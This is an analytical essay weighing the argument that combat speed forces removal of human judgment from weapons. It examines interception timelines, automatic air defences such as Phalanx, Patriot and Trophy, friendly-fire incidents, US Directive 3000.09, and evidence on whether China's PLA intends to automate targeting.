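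Waiting for approval would shorten the reach of an interceptor in orbit. An interceptor that averages 5 kilometres per second and leaves at once can reach a rocket 450 kilometres away within the 90 seconds. If an officer on duty takes 10 seconds to approve the launch, that falls to 400 kilometres. The area an interceptor can cover grows with the square of its reach, so the United States would have to buy about 27% more interceptors for the same coverage. If approval required a telephone call up the chain of command and took a minute, the reach would fall to 150 kilometres and the shield would need nine times as many interceptors, which would probably make it unworkable.

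The decision may be harder than the one on the ship, because somebody has to judge whether a rocket that has just left the ground is an attack, a test or a satellite launch. With an automatic system, people would still have to make that judgment, but in advance, when they set the firing conditions.

If the interceptors in orbit miss, other defences may get a chance to stop the missile later in its flight. They would have to deal with the decoys, but they would have minutes rather than seconds. Michael's example is therefore a good argument for speed in one layer of a missile shield, but it understates how long the United States has to respond.

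### A hundred drones

In Murray's example of a hundred drones, time is short because there are so many decisions to make. If the drones fly at 50 metres per second and the defenders first detect them 5 kilometres away, they arrive in 100 seconds. An operator who takes 3 seconds to approve each engagement can approve only 33 in that time, so approving all hundred would take four operators. A single approval for the whole group, even if it took 10 seconds, would leave 90 seconds for shooting.

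This assumes that the drones arrive together, that no two operators spend time on the same drone, and that shots take no time. The last assumption matters little. Subtracting 20 seconds for tracking, the shots' flight and the drones' last few hundred metres leaves each operator time for 26 approvals, so four operators are still enough.

Other changes matter more. For *k* drones at speed *v*, detected at distance *d*, with an approval time of *a*, the number of operators is roughly

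*k* × *a* × *v* / *d*.

If the drones fly twice as fast, or jamming halves the detection distance, the defence needs seven operators. If each approval takes 10 seconds, it needs ten. A thousand drones would require 31 operators, which is too many for most bases or ships. Group approval removes *k* from the calculation, so it changes the result more than any plausible increase in the speed of individual approvals. It works only if the operator can be confident that everything in the group is hostile.

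The guns, like the operators, limit how many drones the defence can destroy in time. A gun that spends 3 seconds on each drone destroys 33 in 100 seconds, so the defence would need four such guns even if it removed every operator. Automatic fire helps only if the guns can engage targets faster than people can approve them.

Attacks are not always so concentrated. Task & Purpose describes a Houthi attack of twelve drones and two cruise missiles that lasted 10 hours, an average of one weapon every 43 minutes. Some may have arrived close together, and it is hard to judge the load on an operator from the total number of weapons without also knowing their spacing.

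### How many machines can one person supervise?

Researchers have studied operators who direct their own robots, which is a different job from approving shots at an enemy's. They call the number of robots one person can handle "fan-out". *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator could command eight to twelve. According to the paper, effort rises in proportion to the number of robots when each needs its own commands, and more slowly when one command covers several. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, covers experiments in which workload did not change significantly with swarm size if operators had controls designed for groups.

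The largest field test was part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) measured the workload of two commanders who took turns directing a swarm around a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and gave orders such as "surveil this building", and the software could choose which drones or ground robots to send. In an account from Oregon State University, Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play and says one person could not drive so many vehicles individually.

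Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload from signals such as heart rate, breathing and speech. It classed 377 of 12,181 estimates, about 3%, as overload. The longest unbroken spell of overload lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds. It came during the shift with the most overload, when senior visitors were watching and the team launched as many vehicles as it could. The commander recovered and carried on with the mission, but in the calculation above, a hundred attacking drones would have arrived before that spell was half over.

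The result is encouraging for group commands, but both commanders had helped develop the system, and a conscript with a week's training might do much worse. Other people changed batteries and looked after safety. Some of the vehicles were simulated, including 30 of those available on the busiest shift. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used a model to estimate the visual part of the workload.

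Sudden changes in the number of drones seem to add to the difficulty of monitoring them. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of up to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour. Small changes in swarm size between clips had little effect on accuracy. When the number jumped by eight, accuracy fell below that of viewers who had just watched a swarm of the same size. An attack that appears on the screen all at once is a jump of this kind, but spotting a missing drone is very different from deciding whether to fire. Hunt and colleagues also note that software can do most such monitoring.

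They also consider a universal limit on swarm size impractical, because the limit varies so much with the task and the controls. None of these experiments timed people approving shots at incoming drones, so the 3 seconds in the swarm calculation remains an assumption.

### Seconds, minutes and days

The table sorts engagements by the time between detecting a threat or target and the last useful moment to act.

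| Time available | Engagements | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Close defence against missiles, shells and drones | At best make one quick decision; often only switch on automatic fire beforehand |
| Minutes | Missile defence at longer range, air combat beyond visual range | Approve a target or a group, if the procedure is short |
| Hours or days | Most planned strikes, for example on a harbour or an airfield | Check the target, take legal advice and reconsider |

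The boundaries between these time categories are loose. Two fighters 100 kilometres apart and closing at 600 metres per second have almost three minutes before they meet, but only seconds if they end up in a dogfight. The slower sea-skimmer leaves an officer a full minute if the radar detects it at the horizon, but almost no time if the radar can't distinguish it from the waves until the last mile. Boost-phase interception is also measured in seconds, even though the missile's whole flight takes many minutes.

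Premise 1 is therefore true of some engagements, and nearly all the clear cases are defensive intercepts, which are shots at an incoming weapon. The defender must fire before that weapon hits. An attacker targeting a harbour has no such deadline and can spend another minute on approval without losing the target.

Strikes are harder to approve in time when the target can move. Breaking Defense reported that Murray, in the same conference speech in which he mentioned the hundred drones, warned that commanders in a future war won't have 30 seconds to stand around a map with their lawyer, as he did in Afghanistan. If a mobile missile launcher drives off ten minutes after firing, an officer has time to approve a strike on it, but may not have time to gather the staff first.

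## Machines already shoot down missiles unaided, so what is left to dispute?

Horowitz told Schneider that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons, beginning in the early 1980s. Many of these are defences that fire at incoming missiles without waiting for approval. The main reply to the argument is that nearly all engagements that leave a person only seconds to decide are defensive intercepts, and armed forces stopped requiring a person to approve each of those decades ago. The United States did so while keeping a policy that requires human judgment. The speed of missiles therefore doesn't show that rules on human control must be dropped. To justify looser rules, someone would have to identify an engagement that is too fast for human approval and that the existing rules forbid.

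### How automatic defences work

The Phalanx, the Navy's close-defence gun, fires at least 50 rounds a second. Before switching it to automatic, the crew can set limits, such as directions in which it must not fire. In automatic mode, the radar detects fast objects and the computer calculates whether they are heading for the ship. If one is, the gun opens fire when the object is roughly a mile away. The radar tracks both the target and the bullets, so the computer can correct the aim during the burst. The Phalanx has no equipment for asking an aircraft to identify itself. A sailor can order it to hold fire, but the burst may be over by then.

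Aegis is a much larger system that connects a warship's radar to missiles with a far longer range than the gun. Officers write firing rules in advance, based on a target's speed, altitude, distance, bearing and response to an identification signal. In the most automatic setting, the computer launches missiles at any target that matches an active rule. In less automatic settings, it recommends a target and the crew decides whether to fire. No missile can launch until somebody turns a key in the firing circuit, and turning it back prevents further launches.

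Patriot does a similar job on land. Its radar tracks an object, and its computer uses mainly the way the object flies to classify it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or a missile that homes in on radars. In semi-automatic mode, a soldier in the control van presses a button to engage. In automatic mode, the battery fires at targets in the permitted classes unless a soldier stops it. Marrow (2024), in *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?*, notes that both Patriot and Aegis have long had fully automated modes for threats too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

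Israel's Iron Dome protects towns and bases from rockets. Soldiers mark the areas to defend before an attack. The computer predicts where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. It plans an interception for each of the others, and according to most public accounts, a soldier still approves or cancels it within seconds. The machine does the sorting that would take a person longest, so the soldier's decision adds little delay.

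A tank crew under attack has no time for even a brief decision. Trophy, another Israeli system, defends vehicles against rockets and anti-tank missiles. The crew switches it on, preferably with no infantry close by. Small radars detect a projectile, the computer calculates whether it will hit, and a launcher sprays metal into its path. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 300 metres per second arrives in a third of a second, and a person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on. The crew can switch Trophy off after a mistaken shot but cannot prevent it, so the human is out of the loop for each shot.

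### Why an incoming missile is an easy target to choose

The computer can test whether something is incoming with a little geometry. Suppose an object is at distance *r*, and its course differs by an angle *θ* from the straight line to the ship. If it keeps going straight, it will pass the ship at a distance of

*r* × sin *θ*.

A missile 2 kilometres away and heading 3 degrees off target would miss by about 105 metres. Officers can set the gun to fire only when the predicted miss distance is small and the object is approaching above a certain speed. The calculation doesn't require guessing anyone's intentions. A drone searching for tanks has no such test, because it must distinguish a tank from a tractor and an enemy's tank from an ally's, and its target may be standing still.

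The target is also an object rather than a person, so a gun that fires at a bird or a piece of debris usually wastes only ammunition. The gun also covers a small area, so a crew can keep its own aircraft away from a gun that reaches 1.6 kilometres much more easily than from a missile that reaches 100 kilometres and covers about 4,000 times the area.

These advantages don't always occur together. An airliner descending towards an airport behind the ship may be heading straight for the ship, and at 250 metres per second it is only slightly slower than many anti-ship missiles. Altitude separates the two much better, since airliners don't fly 5 metres above the sea. Automatic fire is safest when the firing rule describes something that no friendly or civilian aircraft would do. The worst accidents with air defences happened when a machine or its crew mistook a friendly or civilian aircraft for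 a missile or an enemy fighter.

### When the defences shot at the wrong thing

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, strips of metal that confuse radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. An automatic Phalanx gun on the frigate USS *Jarrett* mistakenly fired at the chaff, and several bullets hit the *Missouri*, but nobody was hurt. Somebody had also made a mistake by leaving the gun in automatic mode with a friendly ship in the line of fire.

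Mistakes by the Patriot missile system killed people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the jet as a radar-seeking missile. A British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad for the weapons Iraq had, that the battery lacked some identification codes, and that the aircraft's own identification equipment had probably failed. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and they accepted the computer's classification and fired.

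The board also found that the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Had they waited a minute, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, and the aircraft would have been saved. This counts against Kendall's claim that anyone who intervenes will lose, because the battery had a human in the loop who acted too fast. But waiting could be fatal against a real missile, and the crew could not be sure which they faced.

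In another Patriot engagement, on 2 April, the system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Scharre's later reconstruction, an officer who did not intend to fire ordered the launchers to a ready state, without realizing that this would allow them to launch because the battery was in automatic mode. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar that had locked onto the aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

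The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later noted that Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. When aircraft outnumber missiles so heavily, even a very accurate classifier is dangerous. If the system mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would be friendly aircraft. Many sorties never came near a Patriot, so the figure is only illustrative. But a defence that performs superbly on a test range with many missiles may do much worse in combat, where most of the objects it tracks are friendly aircraft.

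John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for decades and studied the human side of these accidents. He found that crews trusted the automation without questioning it, partly because the Army had trained them more in routine drills than in judging an unclear air picture. He concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. He also stressed that people are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right and then taking over within seconds, and argued that the Army needed to rethink what it asked of operators as well as train them better.

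Hawley's work weakens a common defence of these weapons, that a person can always step in. Armies cannot count supervision as a safeguard merely because a soldier is at the console. But the work doesn't imply that they should remove the soldier, since a better-trained crew might have doubted the computer's classification of the Tornado and waited a little longer before firing.

People can also make mistakes when the machine's data are correct. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them, but the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and decided to fire less than four minutes after first learning of the possible threat. The Navy's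 investigators concluded that the system had worked and that stress had led the crew to misread its data. They also criticized the large display screens, which didn't show altitude.

Supporters of automation can fairly cite this case, because a computer would not have misreported the airliner's climb as a descent. It is less certain that a computer would have held fire. That would depend on the rules its officers had written, and the airliner was approaching a ship in combat without answering radio warnings.

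In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook two F/A-18s from their own carrier, the USS *Harry S. Truman*, for Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. They shot down one jet, whose two aviators ejected, and fired at the other but missed. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, judged the captain's decision to fire wrong given the information available, and criticized the crew's poor awareness of what was around the ship and their lack of training with the rest of the carrier group. Problems with the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft contributed, but people misidentified the jets and gave the order to fire.

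The 2026 war with Iran added a friendly-fire case that offers little evidence about automation. In early March, US Central Command announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, and that all six crew members had ejected safely. The announcement did not identify the weapon, but press reports later attributed the shots to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. If those reports are right, the cause was human error and no automatic battery was involved.

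We can't tell from these incidents whether people or machines make more mistakes. We would also need to know how many shots were correct and how many mistaken ones somebody prevented, and prevented shots rarely make the news. The incidents do show how hard it is to assign blame. Kendall told Marrow in 2024 that he wanted a discussion about whom to hold accountable when a weapon does something illegal: its user, designer, tester or somebody in the chain of command. For the Tornado, one could blame whoever wrote the criteria, trained the crew, set up the battery without its codes, or maintained the aircraft.

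### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the revised Directive 3000.09, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". They can exercise that judgment before the fight, by deciding where to switch on a weapon, for how long and against what, so the directive does not require a human in the loop.

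The directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, as an article in War on the Rocks notes. The article also objects to the term "loop" because it suggests continuous supervision, which even many conventional weapons lack.

The directive's phrase "appropriate levels" has also lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The vagueness lets a navy use an automatic gun without breaking its own policy, but it would make it hard to prove that officials had approved a weapon with too little human judgment.

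Other requirements are more concrete. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get an operator's input. Its controls must show trained operators what the weapon will do, what they must do themselves, and how to turn functions on and off.

Most new kinds of autonomous weapon also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, how the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and whether lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Before fielding,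 they must also see evidence that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The directive exempts the main defensive cases from this senior review. The exemption covers a supervised weapon that selects and engages materiel, roughly meaning equipment, for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapon must be defending an installation with people in it or a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people on board. Applied to particular weapons, the rules work out roughly like this:

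| Weapon and use | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Supervised ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles | No |
| Supervised battery that defends a staffed base from another site | No |
| Supervised gun that protects a deployed drone boat | No |
| Missile that engages only a particular group an operator chose | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Automatic jammer that disrupts equipment without destroying it | No |
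| Supervised gun that automatically selects people as targets | Yes |
| Drone that searches an area for any tank of a certain model | Yes |

An exempt weapon still goes through ordinary testing, legal review and procurement. A regional commander needs specific approval to use it in a role outside the exemption, so permission for a gun to shoot at missiles doesn't allow the same gun to target people. For weapons that do need the senior review, the deputy secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't cover the separate requirement for human judgment.

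The directive would allow two responses to Murray's hundred drones. An officer could approve them all as targets in one decision if they form what the directive calls a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. The weapon would then be semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop. If even that one approval took too long, the officer could switch to supervised automatic fire.

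Trophy is harder to classify as supervised. The directive counts a weapon as supervised only if operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A tank crew cannot stop Trophy's first mistaken shot, so officials must decide whether the harm from that shot would be acceptable. The answer probably depends on whether soldiers are walking beside the tank.

Horowitz told Schneider that the directive covers how the Pentagon develops and fields such weapons, which is less than both sides sometimes suppose. Other policies and treaty law govern a commander's decision to use force. They require commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive harm to civilians, and repealing the directive would leave those duties in place.

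### The 2026 update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews afterwards. The stated purpose was to keep up with AI's capabilities while respecting the chain of command. In late July, Just Security described the update as still to come and argued that the directive's definitions needed tightening. The provisions above come from the 2023 text, and an update could change the review, the exemption or both.

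Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that month with concerns about a rapid rewrite, especially one that shortened testing or limited human judgment. The Office of Senator Gallego (2026) listed his questions, including how the new version would prevent autonomous systems from firing on American troops. After the Patriot accidents, that is a reasonable question even about purely defensive weapons. He also asked whether adversaries might deliberately cause such an accident to turn allies against hosting US forces.

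An official who complains that the directive delays useful weapons may be right, but the public can't easily check how much the old review slowed anything down. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about which weapons went through it.

Hegseth has treated delay in counter-drone defence as mainly a problem of paperwork. A memo dated 5 November told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the target as the Pentagon's long approval processes for buying and fielding these weapons. Legal reviews remain, though they now pass through the task force's legal adviser. If a base waits months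 for permission to install a defence, removing the operator who takes three seconds to approve a shot would not shorten that wait.

### What the Red Cross and campaigners want

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, counts automatic air defences as autonomous weapons but does not propose to ban all such weapons. In 2021 it called for bans on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently foresee and those that target people. For the rest, it wanted limits on targets, duration, area and scale, with people supervising and able to intervene in time. For example, it suggested using them only against objects that are military by nature, and only where there are no civilians.

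A naval gun that fires at missiles in open water satisfies most of these limits. A long-range battery under an airline route fits them much less well, though it is just as defensive. Trophy does not easily allow timely intervention, for the same reason it fits the American definition awkwardly. The Red Cross's approach therefore depends less on whether a weapon is defensive than on how far people can foresee and limit what it will hit.

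Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition campaigning for a treaty, also wants to prohibit weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. The Phalanx is therefore a good argument against banning every autonomous weapon, but a weak one against the treaty these organizations want. States at the Geneva talks still disagree over the terms.

Human Rights Watch (2023), however, considered the revised American directive inadequate. It pointed to the directive's own list of what can make autonomous weapons fail, which includes coding errors, broken communications, jamming, spoofing and decoys. Defensive systems are exposed to all of these. An enemy who knows a system's firing rules could send cheap decoys that meet them until the defenders run out of missiles.

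### Where defence turns into attack

The remaining dispute is over weapons that their owners call defensive but that lack what makes a missile intercept easy. The American exemption has already grown. The Department of Defense's 2012 text covered the fixed defence of manned installations and the onboard defence of manned platforms, and it expressly ruled out selecting humans as targets. The 2023 text instead limits targets to materiel, allows the weapon to be elsewhere on a network, and adds the defence of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change". That is fair for a ship's gun, but the new clause on uncrewed vessels goes further than it may seem.

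A drone boat on its way to attack an enemy harbour might carry a supervised automatic gun for its own protection, and the gun might fire on a crewed patrol boat that comes out to stop it. The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels contains no reference to "local defense" or a time-critical attack, and the patrol boat seems to count as materiel even with people aboard. Officials could read the clause more narrowly, and the laws of war apply anyway, but its wording does not clearly exclude this case.

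Drone swarms also blur the line. A defender might send out its own drones to meet an attacking swarm 30 kilometres away. Attackers flying at 50 metres per second would take ten minutes to arrive, which gives a person plenty of time to approve the defence. The defended area would also be about 350 times as large as that of a gun with a one-mile range. Longer reach weakens the case for automatic fire because it gives people more time to decide and the machine more opportunities to hit the wrong thing.

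Supporters point out that when two swarms meet, drones may pass each other in seconds, and jamming may cut them off from their operators. A person could approve a group of targets beforehand but could not direct each collision. This is a strong case for letting the drones divide the approved targets among themselves, but it does not justify letting them look for others once those are gone. That would be a separate decision, and there is usually time for a person to make it.

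Others would extend defence to attacking the launchers, which navies call shooting the archer instead of the arrows. If a launcher can fire six more missiles and the defence uses two interceptors on each, destroying the launcher saves twelve interceptors. A force that shoots only at missiles may run out of interceptors before the attacker runs out of missiles.

That is a good reason to attack launchers, but a weaker reason to do so without human approval. The directive's exemption covers weapons that "intercept" an attack, which doesn't naturally describe a strike on a truck that has finished firing. The geometric test no longer applies because the truck has no flight path, so the defenders must identify it by its appearance or by tracing the missile back to it. The truck also has a crew and may be parked in a town. If it stays for ten minutes, an officer can check the surroundings before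 the strike. The case for automation is stronger when the launcher will disappear in seconds or the weapon loses its link on the way, but the people nearby still need protection from a mistake.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes bringing this whole process under the rules by treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system. This makes sense for networked defences. If one program assigns targets to fifty launchers, reviewing each launcher separately could miss the program that makes those assignments. The proposal would also cover software that at first chooses which missiles to intercept and, after an update, chooses which enemy launchers to destroy.

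The orbital interceptors Michael had in mind are harder to classify, because they are plainly defensive but have no small, fixed area to defend. An interceptor in low orbit travels at more than 7 kilometres a second and circles the Earth in about an hour and a half. It would target a rocket soon after launch, when the rocket may be thousands of kilometres from whatever it threatens and its destination may still be unclear. Michael said the system would only hit something "trying to get you", but somebody would first have to establish that the rocket was doing so.

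Ordinary space launches make that difficult because they could be mistaken for an attack. There were more than 250 attempts to reach orbit in 2024. Designers can remove most false alarms by excluding known spaceports and looking for many launches at once. A single rocket from an unexpected place would still be ambiguous, and shooting down another country's test could start the war the shield is meant to prevent.

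The directive doesn't forbid an automatic interceptor in orbit. But its exemption for "local defense" of staffed installations would be hard to apply to a weapon that defends a continent from space, so the interceptor would probably need the senior review or a waiver.

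## Does the PLA intend to remove human judgment?

Chinese warships carry automatic close-defence guns like the Phalanx, so the PLA already lets machines fire without approval in some cases, as the US Navy does. Premise 3, that the adversary will remove its people from the decision, helps the argument only if China goes further than the United States, for example by letting drones choose their own targets during an attack or letting software decide when an attack begins.

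The evidence comes from military writers, doctrine, purchases and tests, and diplomats, and these sources deserve very different weight. A colonel's essay about the wars of the 2040s doesn't commit anyone to anything. Officers are bound by the orders they receive, and a purchase at least costs money. Diplomats speak for the government, but they also try to influence other governments.

### What Chinese military writers predict

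The best-known evidence for premise 3 is the prediction by some PLA thinkers of a "singularity", a point at which human thought could no longer keep pace with combat. Kania (2017) reported it in *Battlefield Singularity*, a review of open Chinese sources on military AI for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. One of these thinkers, Chen Hanghui of the army's command college in Nanjing, had written in the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, that commanders would at that point have to hand much of their decision-making power to intelligent machines. Chen's prediction closely resembles Allen and Husain's "hyperwar" and appeared more than a year before it.

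Kania judged that the PLA "could prove less adverse" (she evidently meant "averse") to taking humans out of the loop to gain an advantage. In the same sentence, she acknowledged that the PLA recognized the importance of people and machines working together and was probably concerned about keeping control. She added in a footnote that the PLA did not appear to have a formal AI strategy and that its officers probably disagreed. Citing her as evidence of Chinese policy means ignoring these qualifications.

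A more systematic survey for CNA, a US research organization, found that Chen's view was unusual. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) covered 52 articles on "intelligentized warfare", the PLA's term for war shaped by AI. Six Chinese outlets published them between October 2017 and December 2020. The *PLA Daily* ran 69% of them, and researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's highest research institute, wrote more than a quarter.

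Most of these writers expected people to stay in command. They argued that war is still a conflict between people, and that machines can calculate but can't match a good commander's cunning. Some thought people would also be better at finding the weak points in an enemy's machines. One warned that total autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race". A minority expected machines to eventually replace people completely, because war would become too fast and complicated for people to manage. One of them saw the Go champion Lee Sedol's 2016 loss to Google's AlphaGo program as evidence that AI would take people "out of the loop".

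The survey covers published writing rather than polling officers. All six outlets have ties to the Communist Party, the government or the PLA, and Mao's teaching that people rather than weapons decide wars is orthodoxy there. Several writers cite it directly. An officer who expects machines to take over has some reason not to say so in the *PLA Daily*, so the survey may understate how common that view is.

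A larger difficulty is that "humans remain decisive" leaves open who approves a shot. Most of the writers kept people in command at the strategic level but gave them only limited control over machines in tactical fighting. Two writers would have people choose the targets and assign the missions, and the weapons would then scout, strike and assess the damage by themselves. That still keeps a human in the loop if people choose specific targets. In another article, people only set the goals and supply the software and data, which could mean that no person sees a target before a machine attacks it. But the writer who warned of disaster wanted commanders at all levels to make decisions and issue combat orders personally.

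The survey is therefore good evidence that the PLA intends to keep human commanders, but only weak evidence that it won't let drones pick their own targets. Many of the writers surveyed would probably be comfortable with Directive 3000.09, which also lets people exercise their judgment before the fighting starts.

*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025), a later study published in the US National Defense University's journal, covers a single year in more depth. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Just over a third of them, 132, discussed military AI. Forty of those dealt with military decision-making and 27 with unmanned weapons.

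Some of the 2023 writers came close to premise 3. They described three phases in which AI first improves the quality of human decisions, then drafts whole operational plans, and finally dominates decisions from planning through to combat. They thought the third phase likely, partly because AI had outscored 90% of candidates in the US bar exam and might similarly surpass most commanders. Passing a law exam is weak evidence of skill in command, because an exam supplies the problem and so doesn't test whether someone can identify it.

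Others feared that unmanned weapons would escape control, strike first without anyone intending it, or escalate a crisis faster than politicians could manage it, so they called for keeping a human in the loop. They also complained that AI needs huge amounts of accurate, labelled data, while wartime data is unlabelled and the enemy has tried to falsify it. Takagi concluded that the PLA is well aware of these dangers and is pursuing AI anyway, because it believes that a first-class army designs new forms of war while a second-class army only responds to them. He compares this to the air-power theorists of the 1920s, who expected bombing alone to win wars.

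Those technical doubts were about AI as it was in 2023, and AI has improved greatly since. Writers who wanted people in charge only because the machines were unreliable may have changed their minds. Objections based on law, ethics or Party control should last longer, and they were still appearing in 2025. Early that year a *PLA Daily* essay argued that AI should strengthen commanders without replacing them, because it lacks self-awareness and cannot take responsibility. In July three writers warned in the same newspaper that armed humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately, and called for research on the ethics and law of using them.

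Chinese specialists have had practical doubts too. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The articles describe obstacles in data, sensors, communications and testing. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own to train or test AI on. The specialists were writing for each other, so they had less reason than a newspaper columnist to repeat the official line, but they did have a reason to stress problems that their own laboratories could get funding to solve.

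Poor communications could push the PLA toward or away from autonomy. An officer who doesn't trust the AI will want a link to the weapon at all times. But a drone that can't act alone is useless once an enemy jams it, so if the link is likely to fail, the officer may decide that an unreliable autonomous drone is better than none.

### What doctrine says

Doctrine would be stronger evidence than essays, but the PLA keeps most of it secret. In November 2020 the Central Military Commission, through which the Party commands the armed forces, put trial guidelines for joint operations into effect without publishing the text. If the PLA has written rules on who must approve a strike by an autonomous weapon, they are probably in unpublished documents like these.

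The public documents strongly favour AI but are vague about human control. A 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". Pollpeter and Kerrigan quote Xi Jinping telling the 2017 Party Congress that the PLA would speed up the development of military intelligentization, and he mentioned intelligentization three times at the next congress, in October 2022. Top-level support therefore predates the 2022 speech, although Takagi thought the references to intelligentization were new that year. Xi did not announce in either speech that machines would choose targets.

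In 2021, Pollpeter and Kerrigan inferred from disagreements in the articles they reviewed that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of intelligentized warfare, and that it would need one before it could develop a doctrine for using AI. The PLA may have reached one since. Even if it hasn't, it can still buy autonomous weapons, since armed forces often acquire a weapon before working out how to use it.

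### Distrust of officers, and the Party's grip

One argument for premise 3 is that the PLA has a low opinion of its own officers, so its leadership might well prefer to rely on computers. For about a decade, Chinese military media have complained of the "five incapables": some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected.

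Pollpeter and Kerrigan looked for this motive and did not find it. None of the 52 articles they examined proposed AI as a remedy for the five incapables or for similar doubts about the officer corps, although several argued that AI could help China catch up with or overtake American technology. This is only moderate evidence against the theory. The PLA's newspapers do criticize officers, so an author could have made the connection in print, but authors may be more reluctant to tell those officers that a machine should replace them.

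Even if the motive is real, it applies mainly to junior and middle-ranking officers. Suppose a theatre commander doesn't trust a captain to pick the right target. Software could pick the target instead, or it could send the captain's picture of the battlefield up to the commander, who would pick it. The second option uses a lot of AI and keeps a person in the loop, but it is slower because the information has to travel up the chain of command and the decision has to travel back down. The second option also suits a Party that wants to control its army from the top. American advocates of the argument seldom consider that China might use AI to centralize human decisions, which would make the PLA slower in the engagements where they expect it to be faster.

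The Party also insists on Mao's principle that it commands the gun, and it places political officers throughout the PLA to enforce this. In June 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers at the PLA's National Defence University had built an AI commander with full authority over simulated forces in computer war games. The newspaper said the system was confined to the laboratory because only the Party may command the armed forces. PLA researchers are therefore willing to explore putting a machine in supreme command, but the Party has a strong reason to keep it out of real operations.

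Xi's purges make the Party's preference harder to judge. In January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, China's most senior general. A leader who can't trust his generals may find machines attractive because they can't plot against him. But people have to write and update the software, and a coup by programmers might be harder to detect than one by generals. On balance, the Party's fear of losing control probably makes it want humans to decide when to start a war or a major attack. That fear matters much less to whether a drone may choose between two tanks once an attack is under way.

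### What the PLA buys and tests

At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed drones designed to accompany crewed fighters, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots. A parade shows what a government wants others to believe it has, but equipment contracts also point to heavy investment in uncrewed weapons. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a CSET report, examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020. Intelligent and autonomous vehicles were the largest category, and comparatively few contracts concerned command and control.

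If the PLA had planned to hand command to machines soon, it would probably have spent more on command systems. But these contracts were public, and a military is likely to classify a system that directs its forces in war. A contract for an autonomous vehicle also reveals little about who approves its attacks, since the buyer may want it to navigate by itself but wait for permission to fire. A later CSET study covered almost 3,000 award notices from 2023 and 2024, but focused on which companies and universities supply the PLA.

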